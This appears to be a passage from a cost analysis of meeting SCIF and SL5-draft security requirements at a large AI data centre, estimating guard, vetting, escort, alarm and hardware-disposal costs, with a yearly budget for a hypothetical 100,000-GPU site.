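The cost of a government review is easier to estimate. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) spent more than $160 million on its industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025, according to *GAO Finds Critical Gaps in DOD Industrial Security Program*, a summary of an audit. That is about $35,000 for each of its 4,600 security reviews, though the actual cost is probably lower because the staff also do other work. A SCIF's accrediting official usually belongs to a different agency and may take longer to review a large AI hall. But even a review several times as expensive would add little to the yearly cost if it happened every five years.

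### Guards, alarms and paperwork

Guards are likely to be the largest security cost unrelated to hardware changes. Thiergart and colleagues want guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock protected material in safes when they leave, and within five minutes if they leave it out. Staff cannot lock a running rack in a safe, so an AI hall would need the five-minute response.

The local police probably can't respond that quickly on a reliable basis, so the site needs its own response force. If guards take two minutes to set off and then drive at 15 miles an hour, they can reach a hall three-quarters of a mile away in time. One guard station could therefore serve most sites, but a long campus might need two. Each position staffed day and night takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and one employee works roughly 1,800 of them.

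Under the SCIF rules, a person cleared for the material must also come to inspect the room and reset the alarm, normally within an hour. A site with cleared staff on every shift already has someone to do this.

Testing the alarms costs little. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires tests twice a year. The tester must take four steps at a set pace, wait a few seconds, and repeat this throughout the room from different directions. The motion sensors must detect at least three of every four attempts. In a hall with twelve 200-foot aisles, walking every aisle in both directions would take about an hour.

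Alarm faults could cost more. A technician must start repairs within four hours, and until the alarm works again, either cleared staff must stay in the hall or guards must watch the outside. Each section of the alarm system may produce no more than one false alarm in 30 days. Alarms set off by changes in the environment count as false, so the strong airflow in a data hall could cause them if the sensors are badly placed.

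Each year, the security officer must inspect the SCIF, send the results to the accrediting official, review the operating procedures, update the emergency plan and run a drill. The officer must keep visitor logs and alarm records for two years. For a hall that seldom changes, these tasks might take one person a few weeks a year.

An operator that leases its hall may pay some of the annual accreditation costs through its rent. In federal leases, the landlord must maintain and replace the cameras and alarms it installed, and the operating rent covers the cost, according to Stolley and colleagues. They expect newly accredited space to rent for more but don't estimate how much more. A private operator should check whether its lease covers alarm maintenance before budgeting for it separately.

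### Vetting and the shortage of technicians

Staff vetting is one of the few costs with published prices. In fiscal year 2027, DCSA charges agencies $5,890 for a Tier 5 background investigation, the level used for Top Secret clearances, or $6,240 if it also decides whether a Defense Department applicant should get the clearance (DCSA, 2025). Continuous automated checks then cost $83.40 to $94.80 per person per year. Monitoring 300 cleared employees would therefore cost less than $30,000 a year, plus the cost of investigating new hires.

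The SL5 draft would be much more expensive to follow because it calls for rescreening people in the most sensitive jobs every 13 months. A traditional Tier 5 reinvestigation costs DCSA's customers $3,230, so repeating one that often would cost about $3,000 per person per year, over 30 times the price of continuous vetting. An AI company would also have to hire private investigators, who can't use all the records the government can. Still, rescreening 300 people would cost less than $1 million a year.

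The wait for a clearance is a bigger problem than the fee. The average wait for a Top Secret clearance is about eight months according to ClearanceJobs, but the true figure is uncertain because GAO found that more than 60% of the 2024 clearance data it reviewed was inaccurate or incomplete. If 20% of a team of 50 technicians leave each year and each replacement waits eight months, about seven positions are vacant at any time. The operator can employ seven extra people, hire people who already have clearances, or have new recruits work under escort.

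Technicians with both a clearance and experience with liquid-cooled AI racks are probably fairly rare, and other accredited sites want to hire them too. Higher salaries help one operator hire them but don't increase the number of eligible technicians. Training people who already have clearances would increase that number, though it takes time.

### Escorts and working in pairs

At a SCIF, the security officer decides how many uncleared workers one escort may supervise. Escorts must watch those workers continuously, and the facility must use lights, signs or another warning to alert everyone else that uncleared people are present. An officer might let one escort supervise four installers in an empty hall, but require one escort for each technician working beside running machines.

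Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the draft's highest clearance enter a Red Zone unescorted or act as escorts. Even an employee one level below would need an escort, who would have to log everything the employee did. Vendors' engineers would also need escorts, so a company couldn't easily handle a sudden rush of work by bringing in the manufacturer's staff.

The draft also requires two authorized people to be present at all times, which could mean two different things:

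- Nobody may work alone. If a site has 180 repairs a week and each takes two hours, the second person adds about 18,700 hours a year, or $2.1 million at $111 an hour.
- Every hall must have two people in it day and night. A site with five halls then needs 50 people, at a cost of $10 million a year if each costs $200,000. If an ordinary site would already have one technician in each hall on every shift, the extra cost is $5 million.

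The first reading is closer to the usual meaning of two-person integrity, and it would let the operator leave a hall empty with the alarms on. The second would cost more, but the pairs would have plenty of time to do the repairs themselves.

Replacing whole racks requires far more escort work than repairing them. Suppose an operator replaces 1,389 racks in three months, and uncleared installers spend 100 working hours on each. With one escort per installer, the operator needs about 300 escorts. If each rack takes 40 hours and one escort can supervise four installers, the operator needs about 30. Either way, the operator has to start vetting escorts well before the racks arrive, and has little escort work for most of them afterward.

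Waiting for an escort can also delay repairs. At the top of the estimate, a site with 100,000 GPUs has 144 server failures a week. If finding an escort adds 12 hours to each repair, about ten more servers are out of service at any time. If each server has eight GPUs that could earn $2.35 an hour (the price of a one-year H100 contract in March 2026), the lost time is worth $1.7 million a year. A site can afford that if spare servers can take over. But if one failure stops a training job on all 100,000 GPUs, each hour of waiting costs $235,000.

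### Parts that can't be returned or sold

An operator normally pays little or nothing to replace a GPU that fails under warranty, but may have to buy a new one if staff destroyed the old one's firmware chips. At the higher of the two replacement rates measured on the Delta supercomputer, a site with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 830 a year, which would cost $33 million at an assumed $40,000 each. If 3% of the GPUs failed each year, which is consistent with Delta's small sample, the cost would be $120 million. Where two GPUs share a board, technicians might also have to destroy a working GPU each time the other failed.

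If the purchase contract let the operator keep failed GPUs for a fee of 10% of their price, the $33 million would fall to $3.3 million. This arrangement saves nothing after the warranty expires, because an ordinary operator would then have to buy replacements too.

Retired GPUs could be much more expensive. The yearly loss is the number of GPUs that the operator retires each year multiplied by what a buyer would have paid for each one:

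| Age at retirement | GPUs retired per year | Assumed resale price | Yearly loss if all are destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight years | 12,500 | $500 | $6 million |
| Five years | 20,000 | $4,000 | $80 million |
| Three years | 33,333 | $10,000 | $333 million |

A three-year-old GPU could plausibly sell for $10,000 while demand is strong. Rented at $2.35 an hour, an H100 can bring in more than $20,000 a year before running costs. But resale prices could fall quickly if several large operators sold their old hardware at once.

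The loss is also zero if the operator never meant to sell. An operator with spare power could move old racks into another accredited hall and use them to run finished models. It could also sell them to another accredited site, although there would be few buyers and the new owner's official would have to agree. Fitting new firmware chips might make the boards usable again, but a buyer would want a large discount for the trouble and the loss of the manufacturer's support.

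Before buying any GPUs, an operator should therefore ask the accrediting official what may leave the hall. If the official will let memory leave once staff have erased and checked it, the operator can keep most of the GPUs' resale value, which could be worth more than any other saving in the security budget.

### A yearly budget for 100,000 GPUs

The budget below is for a hypothetical site with 100,000 GPUs in 1,389 racks across five halls. It covers only what accreditation adds to the cost of an ordinary AI site, which would have some guards and technicians anyway. The low case is a SCIF with an accommodating official and racks that last eight years. The high case follows a strict reading of the SL5 draft, with racks that last three years and no used parts leaving the site intact.

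The failure rates, rack lifetimes and GPU rents come from published data, and the vetting and review prices from the government figures. The other prices and the staffing levels are assumptions that an operator should replace with its own figures. A cleared technician or escort costs $150,000 a year in the low case and $200,000 in the high case, or about $83 and $111 per hour worked.

| Cost | Low-case assumptions | High-case assumptions | Low, $ million | High, $ million |
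|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed for the site** | | | **2.8** | **12.0** |
| Guards and alarm response | 4 extra round-the-clock posts; $100,000 per guard | 12 extra posts; $150,000 per guard | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Security officers, including self-inspections and drills | 4 people at $200,000 | 12 people at $250,000 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| **Grows with halls or staff** | | | **1.5** | **13.4** |
| Alarm upkeep, reviews and TSCM searches | $50,000 per hall for alarms; one hall reviewed and searched each year, at $35,000 and $100,000 | $200,000 per hall for alarms; all five reviewed and searched each year, at $35,000 and $200,000 each | 0.4 | 2.2 |
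| Shielding upkeep | $40,000 per hall | $180,000 per hall; every rack door cleaned three times a year, taking two working hours each time; $500 of parts per rack | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Vetting | 100 people; 20% replaced each year; continuous checks | 300 people; 20% replaced each year; rescreening every 13 months | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Second person in each hall | None | 25 people | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Shortage of eligible technicians | $15,000 more pay for 25 people; 3 extra staff | $40,000 more pay for 25 people; 7 extra staff | 0.8 | 2.4 |
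| **Grows with hardware changes** | | | **7.9** | **382.1** |
| Inspecting new GPUs and recording changes | 3,000 inspections of half an hour; 70 records a week | 33,333 inspections of half an hour; 180 records a week | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Escorts for rack replacements | 174 racks; 40 hours each; one escort for four workers | 463 racks; 100 hours each; one escort per worker | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Slower repairs | 58 a week; 2 extra hours each | 144 a week; 12 extra hours each | 0.1 | 1.7 |
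| Failed parts kept or destroyed | 10% fee on 364 GPUs at $30,000 and 2,652 other parts at $500 | Full price of 832 GPUs at $40,000 and 6,656 other parts at $1,000 | 1.2 | 39.9 |
| Lost resale value | 12,500 GPUs at $500 | 33,333 GPUs at $10,000 | 6.3 | 333.3 |
| **Total** | | | **12.2** | **407.5** |

Each change takes 15 minutes to record in both cases. The slower repairs each idle eight GPUs worth $2.35 an hour.

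Lost resale value and failed parts make up 61% of the low total and 92% of the high one. Without them, the budget would be $4.7 million in the low case and $34.3 million in the high case. Guards are the next largest item in both. Doubling the spending on TSCM searches, alarm upkeep and vetting would not change either total much.

Costs unrelated to hardware changes come to $4.3 million a year in the low case and $25.4 million in the high case. The higher figure is about a quarter of Livermore's yearly security budget. That seems reasonable for five heavily guarded halls, though the comparison doesn't test the individual assumptions.

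We can judge whether these totals are large by comparing them with the site's ordinary running costs. At 120 kilowatts each, the racks would use about 167 megawatts, or 200 megawatts with cooling and other losses. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $105 million a year. If staff, maintenance, insurance and everything else cost another $95 million, the site's running costs would be $200 million a year, not counting hardware depreciation.

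| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation without lost resale value | $5.9 million (3% of running costs) | $74.2 million (37%) |
| Accreditation with lost resale value | $12.2 million (6%) | $407.5 million (204%) |

Running costs could easily be higher than $200 million. At Zeoli's estimate of about $0.40 an hour for an A100, running 100,000 GPUs would cost about $350 million a year. The low total would then be 3% of running costs and the high total 116%.

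The high total is also a pessimistic case rather than a forecast, because it combines short-lived racks, strong resale prices and the strictest disposal rules. If the racks lasted five years and the old GPUs were worth $4,000 each, lost resale value would fall to $80 million. With the other high-case assumptions unchanged, the total would be about $154 million, or 77% of running costs.

### Whether a large site makes the cost small

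One argument that accreditation is affordable is that a large site spreads the cost over more GPUs. Guards and security officers cost only $28 to $120 per GPU a year at this site, and a site with 10,000 GPUs that needed the same number of staff would pay ten times as much per GPU. A larger site can also afford its own repair bench and bargain harder over failed parts. By this argument, a company that spends billions of dollars on chips shouldn't worry about a few million dollars for security.

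That argument works for guards but not for much of the rest of the budget. Ten times as many racks need roughly ten times as many escort hours, and ten times as many old GPUs lose their resale value. Waiting for approval also costs more when more hardware sits idle. A three-month wait for $1 billion of racks with a 30-month life costs $100 million, more than everything in the high case except lost resale value.

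Staffing may be harder at larger sites. A small site might borrow a few cleared escorts from a nearby contractor for a refresh, but a site that needs 300 for three months could exhaust the local supply. Replacing one hall at a time over 15 months would reduce the number of escorts needed at once to about 60. The operator would then have to keep some old racks running for another year, and might still be installing the last new ones when the next generation went on sale.
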